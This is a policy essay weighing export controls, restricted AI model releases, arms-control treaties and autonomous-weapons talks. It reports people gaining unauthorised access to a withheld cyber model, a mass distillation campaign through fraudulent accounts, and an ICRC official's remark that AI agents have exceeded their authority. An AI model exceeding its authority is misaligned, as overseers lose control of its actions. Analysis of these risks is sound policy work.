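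Chinese developers have themselves complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts to research. A company might exaggerate its shortage to excuse trailing its rivals or to hide its use of smuggled chips, but these complaints are consistent with the production figures.

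### Whether the controls backfired

Huang mainly objects that bans push China to build a better chip industry. He repeated this to Congress on 1 December, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He also argues that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. He has a large financial interest in those sales, since he has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. But some officials accepted his reasoning, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the US government approved H200 exports partly in the hope of slowing China's push for independence.

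Supporters of the controls reply that China's push for self-sufficiency in chips began long before them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List that year, so there was already some American pressure, but the 2022 rules cannot have started the effort.

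The controls may still have sped up China's development of its own AI chips. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power, because Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy worse chips from Huawei. The controls gave them a reason, so it is fair to blame the controls for some of the growth in demand for Huawei's chips. The new customers brought Huawei money and practical experience with its chips.

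However, demand leads to more chips only if factories can make them, and the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit that production. The backfire argument is therefore much stronger against banning chips alone than against banning both chips and the means of making them. The controls on machines also have gaps. Supporters of the MATCH Act say that Chinese firms can buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

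The H200 decision came close to testing Huang's theory that American sales keep China dependent. If the theory were right, the Chinese government should have let the chips in. Instead, it left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong and kept supporting Huawei and other local producers. Huang could answer that the government had already learned from earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. If so, lifting a ban no longer undoes whatever harm the ban did.

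Evidence to the end of 2026 suggests that the controls have reduced China's computing power more than they have increased it. This could change if Chinese firms master advanced memory and lithography and then produce more than they would have without the controls. In that case, the controls would have given the United States some years of advantage but a stronger competitor later.

### What the lag between models measures

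The controls look weak when judged by how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Chinese or open-weight models lagged about four months behind the leaders. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chinese and open-weight models overlap because Chinese firms publish most of the strongest open-weight ones.

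These figures are weak evidence about the effect of chip controls, because they don't show how long the lag would have been without them. Chinese developers might have been level or ahead. Many of the Chinese models also ran on Nvidia chips that their developers had bought legally, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers, so the lag may be short because of gaps in the controls, not because chips don't matter.

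Followers also need less computing power than pioneers. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so someone has to run large experiments to find out which ones work. A company that reads about the ideas that worked, or trains on the outputs of a rival's model, avoids much of that computation.

Comparing countries' best models also leaves out how many copies each country can run. Suppose one country has 10 million chips and another has 1 million, and each uses 500,000 to train its best model. The two models may be equally good, but the first country has 9.5 million chips left for research and customers, while the second has only 500,000. That shortage would limit how widely the second country's businesses and army could use AI long before it showed up in a ranking of models.

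How much capability a developer lacks when it is a month behind depends on how fast capability is growing. A developer four months behind the leader has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only about 11 per cent less than the leader if it doubles every two years.

The lag is more useful for judging restrictions on models, because it shows roughly how long a company can keep a dangerous ability scarce by withholding its own model.

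### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, they were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software.

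OpenAI restricted access to the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It began releasing the model in September 2026, after identifying it as its first model to reach the cyber risk level it calls Critical. Paying customers get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions. OpenAI said it would widen access and relax the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

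Anthropic's approach depends on the security of everyone it lets in, and within weeks Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems. OpenAI's approach depends on its filters, because the ability exists in a model that millions of people can query, but it takes very little away from ordinary customers.

Anthropic's lead over other developers of closed models was short. By the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on sale with safeguards, did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tests. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. If the lag of four to seven months that the institute measured held, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match Astra between January and April 2027. These dates are extrapolated from a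 lag measured across many tasks, which may be wrong for the most dangerous ones.

As with any staged release, a seven-month head start mainly helps defenders who can act quickly. The operator of a water plant with 20-year-old control software may not be able to fix the software in that time, and Project Glasswing did not give every such operator access to the model.

### Theft, copying and open release

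A restricted release also assumes that the developer can keep control of its model's weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download, without needing to hack into Meta. Companies that never hand out their weights avoid this risk, but still have to guard against theft.

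A rival can also imitate a model without having its weights by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company favours tight chip controls, so it has an interest in explaining its rivals' progress this way.

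Distillation can copy a restricted ability only if the copier can get answers that use it. Sixteen million answers about programming would improve a rival model's programming but reveal little about an ability withheld from users. Withholding an ability can therefore slow copying as well as direct misuse. The copier also needs chips to train and run its model, so chip controls limit what it can do with the answers.

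Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither kind of control can do much to keep the model from dangerous users, and the United States doesn't decide whether Chinese developers publish theirs. A rule that bound only American firms would delay open release only by as long as Chinese models lag behind American ones. An agreement that included China would require persuading Chinese companies to give up one of their main ways of winning users abroad.

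### Armies, small states and terrorists

The chip controls are meant to hold back China's military, but the military may be the Chinese user least affected by the shortage. It needs far fewer chips than a company serving hundreds of millions of people, and the government can give it first claim on any chips that enter the country or that Huawei makes.

Some chips have reached buyers with military links. C4ADS (2024), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated organisations buying restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. Several were already on the Entity List for supporting military modernisation. The search shows that listed organisations could get chips, but not how many more they wanted and couldn't get.

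Much military AI doesn't need a frontier model. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that armed forces can build narrow models for particular tasks, which may do those tasks better than general models. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, for example, can run on modest hardware. Chip controls are more likely to affect uses that need large amounts of computing, such as simulating weapons or running thousands of AI agents at once. The controls may also slow the commercial developers whose models armed forces would adapt.

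Smaller hostile states have fewer alternatives. The November 2026 rule covers 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Macau, and most of them have no chipmaker like Huawei. To train a frontier model, they would have to smuggle in thousands of chips or rely on China for them, but all of them could run a downloaded model.

Chip controls mostly don't affect terrorists and criminals directly. These groups don't train frontier models, and they could run one on a few dozen chips, far below the threshold for rented computing power. The controls can still affect them indirectly. If a chip shortage delays Chinese developers, the open-weight models that small groups might misuse will also appear later. But a shortage also gives developers more reason to find methods that need fewer chips, and once they publish those methods, a small group can do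 more with the hardware it has.

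## Whether norms and political change restrain states

A government that never wants a weapon leaves hardly any evidence of its restraint, whereas export controls produce records of refused licences and seized shipments. Researchers have come closest to measuring this kind of restraint for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they know which states joined and when.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty adds

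The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty appears to have a good record. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, North Korea is the only country that has left the treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea comes close to being an exception, since it worked towards a bomb as a member, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

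Supporters think that inspections make cheating riskier and reassure a member's neighbours. Domestic politics may help too, because a government's opponents can attack it for breaking a treaty.

But the record may only show that states without nuclear ambitions were willing to join. Political scientists had already debated this problem over a monetary agreement. Countries that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign trade mostly kept their word, and Beth Simmons concluded that the promise constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the countries that signed were already prepared to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias was a problem but still found an effect when they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed.

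Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made this kind of comparison for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a method that Lupu had adapted from research on parliaments, in which political scientists map legislators by their votes, placing those who vote alike close together. Lupu mapped states by the treaties they had joined. He could then use a state's position to estimate how likely it was to join a particular treaty, and compare members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

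Fuhrmann and Lupu found that members were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after this adjustment. Lupu got mixed results when he applied the same method to three human rights treaties. According to a summary by PoliSciData, he found that the treaty on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but those on torture and on civil and political rights had no notable effect.

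The size of the effect is open to doubt, and perhaps its existence is too. A general willingness to join treaties is only an indirect sign of how much a government wants a bomb. Iraq and Libya both joined the treaty and then sought one. Very few non-members are left to compare with members, and India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely to keep the option of a bomb. The treaty may also have reassured non-members whose neighbours joined, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its effect.

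CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with mixed results and asks whether the question of the treaty's effect is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that data of this kind could never answer it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is better evidence than a simple count of members and non-members, but it can't separate the treaty's effect from that of great-power pressure to obey it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the treaty succeeded largely because the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and made their allies comply.

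### Sanctions and security guarantees

The United States made some of this pressure automatic in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. The sanctions that followed have a poor reputation. Pakistan, for example, lost American aid in 1979 but continued its nuclear programme.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions' poor reputation comes from a selection effect. Governments that would suffer badly from sanctions don't start a programme, so the United States ends up imposing sanctions on those that can bear them. Suppose that ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and aid. The threat of sanctions deters seven of those eight. The other three governments start programmes, and sanctions persuade one of them to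 stop. Someone who looked only at the sanctions imposed would count one success in three, although the policy had kept eight of the ten governments from building a bomb.

Miller finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred new nuclear weapons programmes but failed to halt those already under way. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were also less likely to start one. A general loss of interest in the bomb could explain the decline, but it would not so easily explain why dependent countries abstained more.

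Dependence is hard to separate from protection, however, because many of the countries that traded most with the United States were also its allies. Reviewers of Miller's later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, mostly found his case for sanctions persuasive. One questioned whether Congress could sustain the policy when the two parties disagree so sharply, and pointed out that President Trump had abandoned his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran.

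A threat of sanctions also works only if the target expects them to end when it complies. Miller (2019) therefore recommends prompt relief, backed if necessary by government export credits, since companies may stay away from a country long after sanctions end. He also recommends that the United States prioritise the nuclear issue over its other disputes with the target, which would mean tolerating some bad behaviour in exchange for nuclear restraint.

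A security guarantee offers a state protection in exchange for restraint. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber used statistical analysis to show that states with such guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They also examined South Korea, where President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme soon after the United States said in 1970 that it would withdraw one of its two divisions there, about 20,000 soldiers. In 1976, under American pressure, Park gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium plant.

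The South Korean case supports the argument for guarantees, because interest in the bomb rose when the American promise looked weaker. But Washington stopped the programme by threatening to withdraw its support, so the guarantee also made the threat powerful. Gene Gerzhoy describes a similar case in West Germany, where the United States pressed the government to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty by linking American protection to West German restraint. In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), Alexander Lanoszka finds that alliances do less to prevent proliferation than most people think, and that once an ally has started a programme, its economic and technological dependence often gives its protector more influence than the military promise does.

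A promise to defend an ally discourages it from building nuclear weapons only while the ally believes the promise. In recent polls, more than 70 per cent of South Koreans have favoured having their own nuclear weapons, although their government remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine received much weaker assurances when it gave up its Soviet weapons in 1994. Russia was one of the states that gave those assurances, and its invasions in 2014 and 2022 have made it harder to offer another country the same bargain.

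### Countries that changed course

Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya all gave up programmes at a time of political change at home or abroad. Each also had other reasons to stop.

| Country | What it gave up | Political change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, 1990–91 | The white government prepared to share power | Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and sanctions were hurting |
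| Argentina and Brazil | Secrecy and military options in their nuclear programmes, 1990–91 | Military rule ended in 1983 and 1985 | Relations had improved since 1979, and money was short |
| Libya | Unused enrichment equipment and a weapon design, 2003 | Gaddafi stayed in power but sought better relations with the West | Sanctions, the invasion of Iraq, the seized shipment and the programme's failures |

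For South Africa, Sagan's argument rests on President de Klerk's request for a plan to dismantle the bombs in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. But the local threat had begun to recede earlier. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement under which Namibia would become independent from South Africa and about 50,000 Cuban soldiers would leave Angola. The South African government had feared Soviet-backed forces on its border, so it had less reason to keep the bombs by the time de Klerk made his request. He also wanted to end his country's isolation. Improved security helps explain why South Africa could give up the weapons, while the coming change of government may explain why it hurried to do so and destroyed the records.

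The return of civilian rule in Argentina and Brazil only partly matches the timing of their nuclear restraint. In 1979 the two countries settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 their military rulers signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Brazil's first civilian president, José Sarney, took office in 1985 and visited Argentine nuclear sites, but Brazil's armed forces kept their secret nuclear programme going. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for nuclear tests. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities.

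Democracy and friendlier relations probably reinforced each other. Civilian leaders had a reason to expose military projects they did not control, and doing so was safer because the neighbouring country was no longer hostile. The case is a modest test of whether political change restrains states, since neither country had a bomb to give up and both kept the right to enrich uranium for civilian use.

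Muammar Gaddafi both started and ended Libya's nuclear weapons programme. His government had been talking secretly to American officials since 1999 and had offered to discuss its chemical weapons. Libyan envoys approached Britain about a wider deal in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began and seven months before Western governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The seizure therefore can't have started the negotiations, though it made the programme harder to deny. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that force alone does not explain the outcome. Sanctions had damaged the economy, some of Gaddafi's advisers wanted foreign investment, and Washington eventually made clear that it wanted Libya to change its policies rather than its government.

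That last assurance did not hold during the uprising of 2011, when NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade. Gaddafi's programme was far from producing a bomb, so keeping it would not have given him a deterrent in 2003, and probably not in 2011 either. But another ruler may only notice that a leader gave up his weapons programme and later lost his life. This makes political bargains less reliable when they depend on promises that later US governments can ignore.

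### Would people use a nuclear weapon if it worked better?

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested Tannenwald's idea of a nuclear taboo on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave people a fictional news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill the same number of Syrian civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the researchers varied the conventional attack's chance.

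When a nuclear and a conventional attack both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance, just over half did. Nearly half said they would approve if the president had already used nuclear weapons, even when a conventional attack would have worked equally well. People who opposed nuclear use mostly worried that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues conclude that the public's aversion depends mainly on how useful the weapon is, whereas a true taboo would hold however useful it was.

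Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey modelled on the American decision to bomb Japan. In the survey's scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and can then either march on Tehran, with 20,000 more American deaths expected, or bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

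| Attack on Mashhad | Expected civilian deaths | Preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

The last row shows that nuclear weapons still carried some stigma, since support was about 11 percentage points higher when conventional bombs killed the same number of people. But raising the death toll twentyfold lowered support by only eight points, a difference that could be due to chance.

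The surveys are weaker evidence about what a president would do. Respondents had to choose between two bad options within minutes, without allies, generals or lawyers to object. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey in 2020 and found that prompting people to think about the ethics or legality of the attack reduced their support for it. Reid Pauly (2018) found that officials and experts who played American wargames during the Cold War were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Norms may therefore depend on procedures that give someone the time and authority to object. The public might not stop a leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

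### Bans on weapons that armies find useful

Wars and secret programmes are a harder test of norms than surveys. Syria used the nerve agent sarin against rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, and the United States estimated that more than 1,400 people died. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

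This removed most of the declared stockpile, but the attacks continued. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and that they also used chlorine, which has many civilian uses. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, but that in September 2024 the OPCW still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete.

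The norm against chemical weapons influenced how Syria behaved. The government denied every attack, and American, British and French air strikes in 2018 punished it for one of them. But President Assad was fighting for survival, and chemical weapons could drive people out of shelters that protected them from ordinary bombs. Disapproval and limited strikes did not outweigh that advantage. Eleven years of treaty membership had not secured Syria's full cooperation, but after Assad's overthrow in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors to help it find and destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme.

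In the UN page's account of 2024, the General Assembly also condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia and Britain, and against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Most of these were assassinations or attacks by an armed group. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russia of widely using chemical agents against Ukrainian soldiers, which Russia denies. States have not returned to the open, large-scale gas warfare of 1915 to 1918, but some evidently think they can get away with smaller uses.

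The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a treaty can fail undetected. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositaries. Soon afterwards, Soviet leaders enlarged their weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and hid much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check that claim. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

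President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States therefore gave up very little by following the ban, which the Soviet Union was able to break in secret. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Soviet officials assumed the United States was cheating too. Inspections might not have found everything, since Biopreparat also did legitimate work, but they could have made cheating riskier and reassured Soviet officials that the United States was complying. A defector revealed the extent of the Soviet programme to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it and ordered it to end in 1992.

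States can also leave a treaty openly. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that Russia, which never joined, had used mines extensively in Ukraine and that they might need mines to slow an invasion. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow members to escape them during a conflict.

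Of the six NATO members that border Russia, only Norway stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. More than 150 other countries also stayed, but few of them face an enemy that might invade with tanks. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. The withdrawals suggest that the norm could get Finland to give up a useful weapon in peacetime but could not stop it from reversing that decision when the threat grew. Norway's decision shows that bordering Russia did not by itself determine whether a state withdrew, though Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

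### What makes autonomous weapons attractive

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones leave every decision about firing to a human operator.

In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries for a 2021 report, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz describes two American survey experiments in which opposition depended on the situation. Respondents were more willing to develop the weapons if they thought other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect American soldiers. The nuclear surveys show a similar pattern, which suggests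 that peacetime polls overstate how much public opinion would restrain a government at war.

Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomy. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is harder to stop. One operator may also be able to direct more drones. Low cost is another attraction. Campaigners quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* warn that the weapons are fairly cheap to make and could multiply quickly. But low cost can also make a government more interested in limits, because its enemies will be able to afford the same weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get them.

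Unreliability has the opposite effect, since commanders don't want weapons that attack their own troops. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told Excélsior that AI agents had shown they could exceed their authority, and that this made regulation urgent. But a military that learns of such failures may improve the software instead of giving up the weapon.

Ukraine's position shows that governments don't always reject rules on weapons they use heavily. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026). A protocol might let Ukraine keep most of the drones it relies on, since many proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

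### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (United Nations) records the first of these resolutions, and their demands have grown stronger since.

| Committee vote | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
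|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completed elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

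The full Assembly later adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that states expressed concern in the text about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but turned against them after the Trump administration took office, so political change can weaken a norm as well as strengthen it.

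The 163 states that voted for negotiations in 2026 make up 84 per cent of the UN's members, far above the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink regard as a tipping point, but no cascade has followed among the main military powers. Voting in favour requires very little of a state, because the resolution isn't binding and most of its supporters don't make such weapons. Nuclear disarmament shows how long this division can last. In October 2026, for the 33rd year in a row, the committee backed a Japanese-led resolution seeking the abolition of nuclear weapons, by 150 votes to seven (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

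China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2026. It says it favours binding rules "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls deliberate ambiguity. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It also defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. For example, a weapon counted only if nobody could switch it off once it had started.

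### The talks in Geneva

On 5 September 2026, the Dutch-chaired expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons after years of discussion, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text contained elements for a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding. The convention's members had to decide what to do with the text at their review conference in November.

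The proposals differed mainly in speed and legal force. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States proposed a five-year process that would lead to a non-binding text. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

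Russia stopped the conference on its first day, 16 November, by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Under the consensus rule, the members could not begin until they had found a way round the objection. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes Russia's representative promising "full, positive and constructive support" the same day. Campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine.

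On 21 November, countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

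The mandate goes further than general discussion, since the experts now have to work on a particular document by a deadline. It imposes no new limit on any weapon in the meantime, but the existing laws of war still require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever software they use. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did. That would avoid the veto, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

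A less ambitious series of summits on responsible military AI has also lost support among the great powers. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed document that about 60 countries accepted in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. The signatories agreed to principles such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and careful testing and training, but they did not agree to give up any weapon.

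### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed on a narrower point, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can easily accept this because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war without human authorization.

The statement doesn't cover everything that leads up to the decision. An AI system might assess whether missiles are approaching, estimate how long the president has to respond and recommend an attack. A person would still give the order but might have only a few minutes to question the computer's advice. Neither government gave the other a way to check its nuclear command software, and it is hard to see how they could without revealing secrets an enemy could exploit.

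In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a broader demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The American, British and French votes show reluctance to let the Assembly set the terms, but not a wish to automate nuclear decisions, since all three countries had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of them. The United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which mainly arranged further discussions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes that resolution as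 part of an effort to understand the technology better.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced another line of communication with China, this one for AI incidents, and a dialogue about very advanced AI. The line could help if one country's AI agents got into the other's networks and officials had to work out whether it was an attack. It doesn't by itself limit what either military may build.

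### What armies have changed

No armed force appears to have publicly cancelled an autonomous weapon because of the UN votes or the Geneva talks, though some have changed their procedures. Since 2012, for example, an American military directive has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and because it is not a statute, the Department of War's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it.

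Outsiders would have trouble detecting restraint even if states exercised it. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in an attack. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones able to attack without a connection to an operator, but they did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets. A software update could also give a remotely controlled drone that ability without changing how it looks.

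The same convention has changed an army's weapons plans before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and that year the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. But the laser was a minor weapon, and armies would lose far more by giving up autonomous drones, especially while both sides in Ukraine are jamming each other's radio links.

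## Whether caution norms hold among leading AI developers

A company can turn down military work without waiting for a treaty, as Google did in 2018. The year before, it had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would still help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, among other things.

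In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. By the end of 2022, however, it was sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion with three rivals. In February 2025 it deleted its list of things it would not build. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

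No law required Google to write the list or to delete it. Google made the pledge in response to employees' protests, and employees seem to have had less influence by 2025. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. Until January 2024 its usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses. It then narrowed the ban to using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic got an agreement of the same size a month later. By then, the main remaining dispute was whether AI should be allowed to kill without human control.

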